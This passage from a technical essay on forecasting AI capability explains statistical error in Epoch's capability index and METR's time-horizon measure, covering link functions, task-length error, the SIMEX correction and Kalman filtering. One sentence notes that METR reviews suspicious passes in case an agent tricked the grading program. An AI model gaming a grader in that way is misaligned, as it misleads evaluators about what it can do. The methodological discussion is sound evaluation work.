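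Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. This shifts their uncertainty into the other models' scores. If the fit overestimates the gap between these two by 10%, all other gains come out about 9% too small. This shared error cancels when the forecaster divides one gain by another. Errors in neighbouring models' scores are also correlated, so a forecaster with access to the draws should calculate each gain within each draw. Combining two published intervals as if they were independent can make the interval for the gain too wide or too narrow.

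### Treating a benchmark as one question

Epoch uses whole-benchmark scores because question-level results don't exist for many benchmarks. This lets it include far more tests but makes the weights partly arbitrary. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single data point, and so do the few dozen problems in a small maths test. If a benchmark's makers split it into two similar halves and reported both scores, it would have about twice the influence on the index without any model answering a new question.

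Overlapping benchmarks also make the index look more precise than it is. Suppose a model has eight scores, each measuring its capability with an error of 2 ECI points. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.71. If four of the eight are coding tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.94, about a third larger. A separate $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark doesn't fix this, because it doesn't account for the error that the coding tests share.

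*Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch AI measures the effect of benchmark choice. Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and discriminations from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. This method produced the gap of several points between Claude Fable 5.1's software and general scores.

### The link-function objection

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forecaster who pools gains from different parts of the scale relies on this claim. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the data cannot support it. Benchmark scores show fairly well which model is better, but the size of the gap between two models comes from the link function, which the researchers chose.

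The table shows the effect on one benchmark by comparing the size of two gains with that of a rise from 40% to 60%, under three link functions.

| Rise in score | Logistic | Probit | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | equal |
| 95% to 99% | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 0.2 times |

The three nearly agree in the middle of the range, but near the ceiling the same four points can be a large or trivial gain. *Rosetta Stone* refitted its data with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4%.

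Combining many benchmarks only partly helps. A model that scores 99% on one test may score 50% on a harder one, where all three curves give similar answers. But the estimated difference in difficulty between the two tests still depends on models that took both, and some of those will have scored near the ceiling of the easier test or the floor of the harder one.

Lewis's objection goes beyond the choice among three curves. The ECI assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch. Suppose we drop this assumption and let each benchmark have any rising curve $h_b(C)$. We can then replace capability with $C'=g(C)$, where $g$ is any rising function, and replace each curve with $h_b(g^{-1}(C'))$. Every predicted score stays the same. If $g$ is the exponential function, four models at 0, 1, 2 and 3 move to 1.0, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the three equal gains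 between them become 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7. Both versions fit any set of benchmark results equally well, so only the assumption of a common shape rules out the second.

That assumption is doubtful. The 30-step test described earlier, which gives credit only when every step is right, has a lopsided curve, while a test of equally hard single-step questions has a symmetrical one. The evenly spread test departs from the assumption less. A logistic curve with a discrimination of 0.33 matches its slope in the middle but predicts a score of 88% at a capability of 6, where the true expected score is 94%.

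Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess federations moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Lewis grants this, but considers AI benchmark data too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, to settle the question.

A second concern is that the benchmarks have changed along with the models. In Lewis's rerun of Epoch's public code, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, and about twice when the penalty on large values was removed. Newer tests may really separate models more sharply, but older ones may also look flatter because most of the models tested on them were already near the maximum score. Either way, the size of late gains relative to early ones, and so the disputed 2024 speed-up, depends heavily on how well the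 fit estimates discrimination.

Lewis concedes that changing the link function would hardly alter the broad picture. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the same index, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of ECI. But a different link function could change finer details, such as whether one version update was larger than another.

That concession helps little in estimating the chance of a jump, because two scales can be almost perfectly correlated even when only one of them shows a jump. Suppose the invented developer releases 20 models, with 18 capability gains of 0.30 and one gain of 1.00 in the middle. The correlation between capability and rank is above 0.99, but the ranks rise by exactly one each time and so contain no jump.

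One proposed remedy is to build the index only from benchmarks with equal discrimination, so that the one-parameter model applies. A unit of capability would then mean the same change in log-odds on every question. Lewis replies that this would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and that general capability could still be almost any increasing function of that measure. He is right, but a forecast about the index itself, or about scores on a named set of tests, doesn't need a true scale of capability. A claim that the next model will be twice as large an advance as the last one does need such a scale, and the ECI cannot provide it.

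### More than one kind of ability

A single number can summarize a model's ability only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is largely true. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). But part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of releases correlate strongly even if they measure different skills. A single scale is therefore less dependable for comparing successive releases, which are close together in time, than these figures suggest.

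Principal component analysis finds a few weighted sums of the benchmark scores that capture as much of their variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such sum gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to computer-use and other agent tasks and negative weight to vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have hidden some specialisation.

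Krumdick and colleagues had no such gaps, because every model answered every question. One factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and up to three stood out from random data. They then fitted a model with several abilities:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(K_1C_1+\dots+K_dC_d-D)}}$$

Each $C_k$ is one ability, and each weight $K_k$ is how much the question depends on that ability. This version predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a version with a single ability, especially when it drew on many tasks. The main data left out reasoning models, though a small test on one gave similar results.

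Hardy and colleagues compared six ability structures on held-out answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The best had one general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. It gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general ability. Letting the separate abilities correlate lowered this to 77%, which suggests that the more flexible structure fitted noise. Even in the best structure, answers to some questions remained correlated after the fit accounted for all the abilities, so error bars that treat answers as independent will be too small.

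The evidence favours one strong general ability and a few weaker ones. The weaker ones hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can matter for a single release because the index depends on the mix of benchmarks. If each release adds 0.2 to one skill and 0.6 to another, an index that weights them equally rises by 0.40 per release. If new benchmarks shift the weights to 20% and 80%, the same progress raises the index by 0.52, which is 30% more.

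How often jumps should occur also depends on why there is a general factor. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. A single deep ability may govern performance on unrelated tasks, or the abilities may be separate and developers may work on all of them at once. If there is a single ability, one discovery could lift the whole index. If the abilities are separate, an index-wide jump would require many separate advances in the same release, so jumps in individual fields should be more common than jumps in the index. The Claude pattern and the heavy spending on specialised training data are weak evidence for separate abilities.

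### Checking a gain on a fitted scale

Before adding an ECI gain to a noise distribution, a forecaster can test how much the gain depends on the scale. The most direct test is to refit the index with another link function, such as the probit or the cut-off straight line, and divide each gain by the median gain in the same fit, because each fit has its own unit. If a gain is four times the median with one link function and twice the median with another, the data don't determine how unusual it was, and the forecaster should keep both values in later calculations.

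To test whether a few benchmarks control the result, *Rosetta Stone* repeated its analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. Its main estimate of progress was 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the repeats gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported than on benchmarks that none of them had. That difference equals two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

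Both tests concern averages over many models. One model in their data had about seven scores, so a single gain can depend on one benchmark. Suppose a new release improves by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.3 units on four equally weighted benchmarks. The average gain is 0.80, just enough to count as a jump in the invented example. Without the fourth benchmark it is 0.30, an ordinary gain. The fourth result may be a real advance in one skill or the effect of a new scaffold, which can be checked against similar benchmarks and the log of test conditions.

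Residuals, the differences between recorded and predicted scores, show where a single number per model fails to predict its results. In the *Rosetta Stone* fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A forecaster should sort the residuals by developer, by benchmark and by release date. If one developer's residuals on coding tests are all positive, adding several coding tests to an index will raise the scores of that developer's models even if it releases nothing new. If residuals near the top of the scale are mostly positive on old benchmarks and negative on new ones, the curves probably have the wrong shape there, and the latest gains are the least reliable in the series.

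## Time horizons and errors in task length

A point on the ECI scale has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon instead expresses capability in terms of how long tasks take skilled humans, usually as the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. This makes gains easy to describe, but it adds a source of error because METR also has to measure or estimate how long people take.

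### How METR estimates a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length and scores AI agents. METR times paid professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. These tasks make up 29% of the suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). An AI agent attempts each task six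 to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff review suspicious passes in case the agent tricked the program.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h\times4^{-1/\beta}$. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

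The tasks belong to 79 families of similar problems. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. METR calculates a 95% interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on randomly resampled data. METR resamples families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers who developed the measure, wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that these intervals have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Few tasks are long enough to show where such a model starts to fail. There was a similar shortage in 2025, when the frontier stood between one and four hours and only 14 tasks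 covered that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

METR's bootstrap interval includes error from the choice of tasks, so it reflects uncertainty about how a model would do on a new suite. A comparison of two models on the same suite has less error, like other paired comparisons. The published intervals can't be used to work out how much less, because the bootstrap resamples each model separately. But the data and code are public, so a forecaster can resample the same task families and tasks for both models each time and compute an interval for the gain directly.

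We can convert the invented developer's gains into horizons by dividing them by the slope. With a slope of 0.6, an average gain of 0.30 log-odds on every task adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of the horizon, which multiplies the horizon by 1.6. A gain of 0.80, the threshold for a jump, multiplies it by 3.8.

### Why errors in task length flatten the curve

Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR estimated the error in the task lengths. On tasks that several people had completed, individual times varied around the task's typical time with a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms, and about 80% were within a factor of three of it. Averaging reduces the error: the geometric mean of $n$ successful attempts has an error of $0.78/\sqrt n$, which is 0.39 for four attempts. Experts' estimates were less accurate than a single timed attempt. Barry compared them with human times on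 tasks that had both and found a standard deviation of 1.05. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

Ordinary regression treats the recorded task lengths as exact, while an errors-in-variables model allows for error in them. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so AI models pass them more often than they would pass tasks that really took that long. Similarly, some tasks recorded as short are really longer, and models fail them more often than expected. Both effects make success seem to depend less on length than it does, so ordinary regression fits a curve that is too flat.

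The slope shrinks by the same kind of ratio as in the regression between benchmark versions. Here the reliability ratio $\kappa$ is the variance of the true log lengths divided by the variance of the recorded ones. If the logarithms of the true lengths and of the errors both follow normal curves, the recorded horizon also moves away from the typical task:

$$\ln h_{\text{recorded}}-\mu=\frac{\ln h_{\text{true}}-\mu}{\kappa}$$

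where $\mu$ is the average log length of the tasks. Suppose that the typical task takes 30 minutes, that true log lengths have a standard deviation of 1.5 and that errors have one of 0.75. The reliability ratio is then 0.8. A model with a true horizon of four hours has a recorded horizon of 6.7 hours, and a model with a true horizon of 15 minutes has a recorded one of 12.6 minutes. A true doubling looks like a rise of 2.4 times. For the invented developer, an average gain would multiply the recorded horizon by 1.9 instead of 1.6, and a jump would multiply it by 5.3 instead of 3.8.

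A uniform stretch in log horizons has little effect on an estimate of jumps, because dividing each gain in log horizon by the median gain removes it. The overall stretch should also be small, because METR's suite covers such a wide range of task lengths. If task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, and each had the larger error of 1.05, the reliability ratio would still be about 0.91.

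Long tasks are more likely than short ones to have estimated lengths, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the fitted curve. These problems stretch the time horizons of the newest models most, which can make the latest gains look larger than equal earlier gains.

### The SIMEX correction

Barry estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but it is easy to add more and see what happens to the horizon. The steps were:

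1. Assume that each recorded length contains random error, with a variance of $0.78^2/n$ in logarithms for a task with $n$ successful human attempts and $1.05^2$ for an estimated one. Barry treated the very short tasks, which METR had timed in a different way, as exact.
2. Choose a multiplier $\lambda$ and add new random error with $\lambda$ times that variance. Make 200 altered datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
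3. Refit the horizon on every altered dataset.
4. Fit the curve $h_\lambda/h_0=e^{b\lambda}$, where $h_0$ is the horizon from the original data and $h_\lambda$ is the horizon with the added error.
5. Extend the curve to $\lambda=-1$, which gives a corrected horizon of $h_0e^{-b}$.

The last step sets $\lambda=-1$ because the altered data contain $1+\lambda$ times the original error variance, and this value makes that total zero. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected figure. This implies a $b$ of about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would raise the horizon by 57% on average.

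The individual simulations varied widely around this average. When Barry added as much error as the data already contained, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase. The extrapolation also relies on a curve fitted only where $\lambda$ is positive, and another curve could fit those points equally well but give a different answer at $-1$. Overall, Barry judged that the correction might lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update, a 30% reduction equals about two months of progress and a 60% reduction nearly five.

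Models released before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about two and a half months before Opus 4.6, showed no substantial bias in their 50% horizons. The correction therefore shortens the most recent horizons in the series and leaves the earlier ones almost unchanged.

A simpler check gave a smaller effect. Barry capped every task length at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks really do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons are not due to a few wildly overestimated task lengths.

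Errors in task length affect 80% horizons differently from 50% horizons, and the 50% horizon is the safer basis for a noise distribution. The errors flatten the fitted curve, which tends to make 80% horizons too short. Barry's rough correction raised them by about 20%, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calculates that 80% horizons fall about tenfold after allowing for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. But METR fits its curve to the pass rates on all tasks, so the curve should already include much of this variation. When Barry tried other reasonable curves on recent models, their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

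### Errors that all tasks share

SIMEX deals with random errors that differ from task to task, but some errors affect every task in the same direction. For instance, METR's paid professionals knew little about the projects they worked on, so they probably took longer than someone already familiar with the code. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise average lengths by about 25%.

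An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it leaves proportional gains unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, probably because the choice of tasks had already made them wide.

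METR also leaves out failed human attempts, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But an attempt abandoned after six hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting such attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The SIMEX correction is about as large but lowers them. Multiplying the two corrections gives a horizon between 10% below and 3% above the published one, though nobody has fitted both at once.

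An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the measured gains. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them sooner. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short, and progress on long tasks would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a colleague's related concern that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

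These errors are shared across models, unlike run-to-run noise. If a task is recorded as twice its true length, the same error applies to every model that attempts it, so it doesn't average out as more models are added. A forecaster who treats it as independent noise in each score, and subtracts $2\sigma^2$ from the variance of the gains, will remove too much variance and make jumps look too rare. It is better to simulate a full set of alternative task lengths, refit all the models on that set, and repeat.

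### What the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 depends on

Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon when Barry wrote, so its fit depended most on assumptions. Until early March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep curves, which flattened them slightly. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table shows how further changes affect the corrected figure.

| Data or method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
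|---|---|
| All tasks, as published | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| All tasks, with the SIMEX correction | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the SIMEX correction | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model extra passes unexpectedly shortens its 50% horizon. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. The curve is fitted to make the recorded results as probable as possible, with a penalty of $-\ln P$ for each result with predicted probability $P$. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the total penalty, ten times as much as a failure with a predicted probability of 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails easy tasks, so the best fit is a flatter curve, which avoids these large penalties but reaches 50% at a longer task length. Once the short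 tasks all count as solved, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

The drop on private tasks has a different cause. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of those five tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%.

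Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised solutions to the RE-Bench tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and notes that the model is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem.

A forecaster would reach very different conclusions from these figures. The published horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours in two and a half months, a factor of 2.4. A four-month doubling time would predict a factor of about 1.5 over that period. On private tasks the horizon rose to 7.2 hours, a factor of about 1.4 if the horizon of Opus 4.5 stayed near 5 hours. The apparent jump therefore depends on a handful of tasks. It may well reflect real progress on optimisation problems, but it is weak evidence of a general jump in software skill.

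Barry also applied SIMEX to other ways of fitting the curve. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 on all tasks. The uncorrected figures in the last three rows are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve | Uncorrected horizon | Corrected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic that never predicts above 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
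| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The corrected horizons agree with each other much better than the uncorrected ones do. The version with one slope for all models barely changes when corrected, probably because errors at the long end can't flatten a slope that many older models help determine. It also made the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. This is a good reason to prefer a shared slope for a history of gains, since it needs much less correction at the frontier.

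### Repeated runs on the same task

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might mean that a model passes each task half the time, or that it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, only 3% of tasks would have given the same result six times in a row.

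Nguyen and Fithian found that, across 26 AI models, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. A logistic fit that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%.

The 60% figure is based on success rates that depend only on the model and task length. The excess therefore arises partly because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and partly because a task can suit one model better than another. Further attempts at the same task add little information about the horizon, as with related questions on other benchmarks. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, six attempts provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts would provide more than two would. Adding tasks would therefore narrow the intervals much more than adding attempts. METR's bootstrap accounts for the correlation by resampling whole tasks.

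### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. In their first model, the log-odds that AI model $j$ succeeds at a task of length $t$ are

$$\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and the spline $f$, which can never fall as length increases, converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the AI models share the same $f$ and the same $\beta$. Their second model is a form of item response theory. It gives task $i$ its own difficulty:

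$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\text{family effect}+\text{task effect}$$

This version allows tasks of the same length to differ, and it includes a separate parameter for the correlation between repeated attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, predicted each group's results from the other four, and judged the predictions on 12 measures of accuracy. Both statistical models did better on average on all 12 than a logistic fit with one slope for all AI models. That logistic fit had beaten METR's original method on all but one measure. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the three fits nearly coincided.

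The fitted curve $f$ was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

For a small gain in ability, the change in log horizon is the gain divided by the product of $\beta$ and the slope of $f$. Suppose that raising the log horizon by 1 normally takes a gain of 0.60 log-odds, but only 0.15 in the flat region. The invented developer's average release would then multiply the horizon by 7.4 there instead of 1.6. Its models would cross the region in one or two releases, while an equally long stretch elsewhere on the log scale would take five or six. The history would appear to jump even though every release made the same gain in ability.

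METR's series largely avoids this distortion because its method fits a straight line through the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's figures therefore measure ability more accurately than they measure human time. For forecasting capability, the abilities $\alpha_j$ or METR's straight-line horizons are the better choice, while the spline-based horizons are better for describing which tasks a model can do. The abilities still depend on the logistic link function, so Lewis's objection to the ECI applies to them too.

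The flat region may be partly an artifact of errors in the human times, which Nguyen and Fithian assume are well measured. Such errors would flatten any real relation between task length and difficulty, especially where the errors are largest or the true lengths are close together. Nguyen and Fithian's conclusion about unequal jumps holds for the suite as METR recorded it, but more accurate times might produce a steeper curve.

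### The November 2026 tasks

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on version 1.1 were unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, introduced harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

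The new tasks reduce the problem for long tasks. When a suite includes tasks well beyond a model's horizon, the model fails at some tasks and succeeds at others, so the position of the curve depends less on the model's results on very short tasks. Having more long tasks also reduces the influence of any few of them, such as the RE-Bench problems that raised the horizon of Opus 4.6.

Errors in task length remain and may have grown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Timing several professionals on a task that lasts a week or more is expensive, and an expert's estimate has a larger error than even one timed attempt. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does as models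 move from timed tasks to estimated ones.

Even with harder tasks, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation could become unusually flat or steep beyond the range of version 1.1, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal it. On a spline-based scale, a flat stretch among the week-long tasks would make ordinary releases look like jumps, while a steep stretch would hide real jumps.

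Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The November update includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Software horizons could therefore jump without a similar improvement in research judgment, and an improvement in research judgment alone could go unrecorded.

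Extending an older history with the new figures requires results from several models on both suites, as with the change from version 1.0 to 1.1. Some of those models need time horizons well below the old 16-hour limit. Joining the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 on the old suite directly to 27 hours on the new one would mix real progress with changes in the tasks and in the bias from task length.

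## Separating noise from real change over time

A real gain in capability usually carries over to a developer's next model, but a lucky test score does not, so later releases provide evidence about earlier ones. When a model scores far above the trend, the gain was probably real if its successor builds on it and probably an error if the successor falls back. Researchers can make this inference quantitatively with a state-space model.

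### A random walk observed with error

Let $C_k$ be the capability of release $k$ and $y_k$ its score, both in log-odds. The simplest state-space model has two equations:

$$C_k=C_{k-1}+\mu+\eta_k,\qquad y_k=C_k+\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, or average gain, and $\eta_k$ is the difference between a real gain and that average, with standard deviation $t$. The measurement error $\varepsilon_k$ has standard deviation $s$. The model assumes that all the $\eta_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are independent and normally distributed, so capability is a random walk with drift. An unusually large real gain raises the starting level for every later model, while an error affects only one score.

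Two successive recorded gains are

$$y_k-y_{k-1}=\mu+\eta_k+\varepsilon_k-\varepsilon_{k-1}$$

$$y_{k+1}-y_k=\mu+\eta_{k+1}+\varepsilon_{k+1}-\varepsilon_k$$

Each gain has variance $t^2+2s^2$. The two gains share only the error $\varepsilon_k$, which raises one and lowers the other, so their covariance is $-s^2$. Dividing by the variance gives the lag-one correlation, the correlation between each gain and the next:

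$$r_1=\frac{-s^2}{t^2+2s^2}$$

*Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012), a paper on trading strategies, derives the same formula and notes that the result always lies between −0.5 and 0. The invented developer's $t$ and $s$ are both 0.10 while scores stay near 50%, so its recorded gains have a standard deviation of 0.173 and a lag-one correlation of −1/3.

A negative correlation between successive gains is therefore a sign of measurement error. It also gives a simple way to estimate both variances:

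$$s^2=-\text{covariance},\qquad t^2=\text{variance}+2\times\text{covariance}$$

For the invented developer, the variance is 0.03 and the covariance is −0.01, so both formulas correctly give 0.01. The formulas fail if real gains are correlated with each other. When developers exploit a new technique over several releases, large real gains tend to follow one another. This positive correlation can cancel the negative correlation from error, so a correlation near zero does not show that the scores are exact.

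### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, a method from engineering, estimates a hidden quantity and updates the estimate after each new observation. Suppose it estimates the capability of the developer's latest model as 0, with a variance of 0.0062, and the next model scores 0.80. The update has five steps.

1. Predict the new model's capability by adding the drift, which gives 0.30. Add the variance of real gains to the old variance, which gives $P=0.0062+0.0100=0.0162$.
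2. Subtract the prediction from the score. The surprise is 0.50.
3. Calculate the Kalman gain, the share of the surprise to accept: $K=P/(P+s^2)=0.0162/0.0262$, or 0.62.
4. Add that share to the prediction. The new estimate is $0.30+0.62\times0.50$, or 0.61.
5. Reduce the variance to $(1-K)P$, which is again 0.0062.

Because the variance ends where it began, the next update will use the same Kalman gain. In general, $P$ settles at the value that solves

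$$P^2=t^2P+t^2s^2$$

The filtered estimate has a standard error of 0.079, compared with 0.10 for a raw score. Once the Kalman gain is steady, the filter is equivalent to exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent data. After adjustment for drift, the three latest scores have weights of 0.62, 0.24 and 0.09, from newest to oldest. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) notes that an advantage of the Kalman filter is that it also gives the uncertainty.

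The filter counts 0.31 of the surprise as real capability, but not all of that is the new release's gain, because the previous model may have been better than its scores suggested. Dividing the surprise in proportion to the variances attributes 0.19 to an unusually large gain, 0.12 to an underestimate of the previous model and 0.19 to error in the new score. The best estimate of this release's gain is therefore the expected 0.30 plus 0.19, or 0.49, well below the recorded 0.80.

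The next model's score changes the estimate for the earlier model. If the recorded gain was real and the next model makes an average gain, it should score about 1.10. The filter predicts 0.91, so the new surprise is 0.19, and the earlier model's estimate rises from 0.61 to 0.65. If the high score was luck, the next model should score about 0.60, and the earlier model's estimate falls to 0.54. Statisticians call this revision of past estimates smoothing.

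Smoothed gains are the best individual estimates, but their spread is too small. For the invented developer, they have a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the true gains and 0.17 for the recorded ones. A forecaster who fitted a noise distribution to the smoothed gains would understate the chance of a jump. Drawing many possible capability histories from the fitted model solves this, because the gains in those draws have the right spread.

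### Why short histories are not enough

With 20 gains, the lag-one correlation has a standard error of about 0.22 when the true value is zero. The invented developer's expected correlation of −0.33 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 65 gains, or 16 years of quarterly releases. In roughly a fifth of 20-gain histories, the correlation would fall below −0.5 by chance, and the simple formula would then estimate a negative variance for the real gains.

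Maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that make the scores most probable, avoids negative values but can set either variance to zero. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, tested the method on 1,400 simulated series of 100 observations each, like those ecologists use to track animals. In 29.6% of the simulations, the estimates of the hidden quantity had errors at least 50% larger than when the fit used the true variances. The fit often put measurement error near zero, so it followed every noisy observation. When the researchers supplied the true measurement error, the share of simulations with such large errors fell to 5.0%.

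The hidden quantity tended to return to an average. The estimation problem was milder, but still present, when the quantity followed a random walk. Most benchmark histories have far fewer than 100 scores. The problem was harder to notice in Bayesian fits because their estimates did not pile up at zero, but many were still biased.

For the invented developer, using an error variance of zero would raise the estimate of $t$ from 0.10 to 0.17 and greatly overstate the chance of a jump. The forecaster should estimate $s$ separately, from reruns or question-level results, and supply it to the fit. A forecaster who knows the error only roughly can supply a range of plausible values instead.

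The table shows how much this helps by giving the approximate standard error of the estimated $t^2$, calculated with large-sample formulas. The true value of $t^2$ is 0.010.

| Data | Standard error of $t^2$ |
|---|---|
| 20 gains, error variance unknown | 0.0074 |
| 20 gains, error variance known | 0.0061 |
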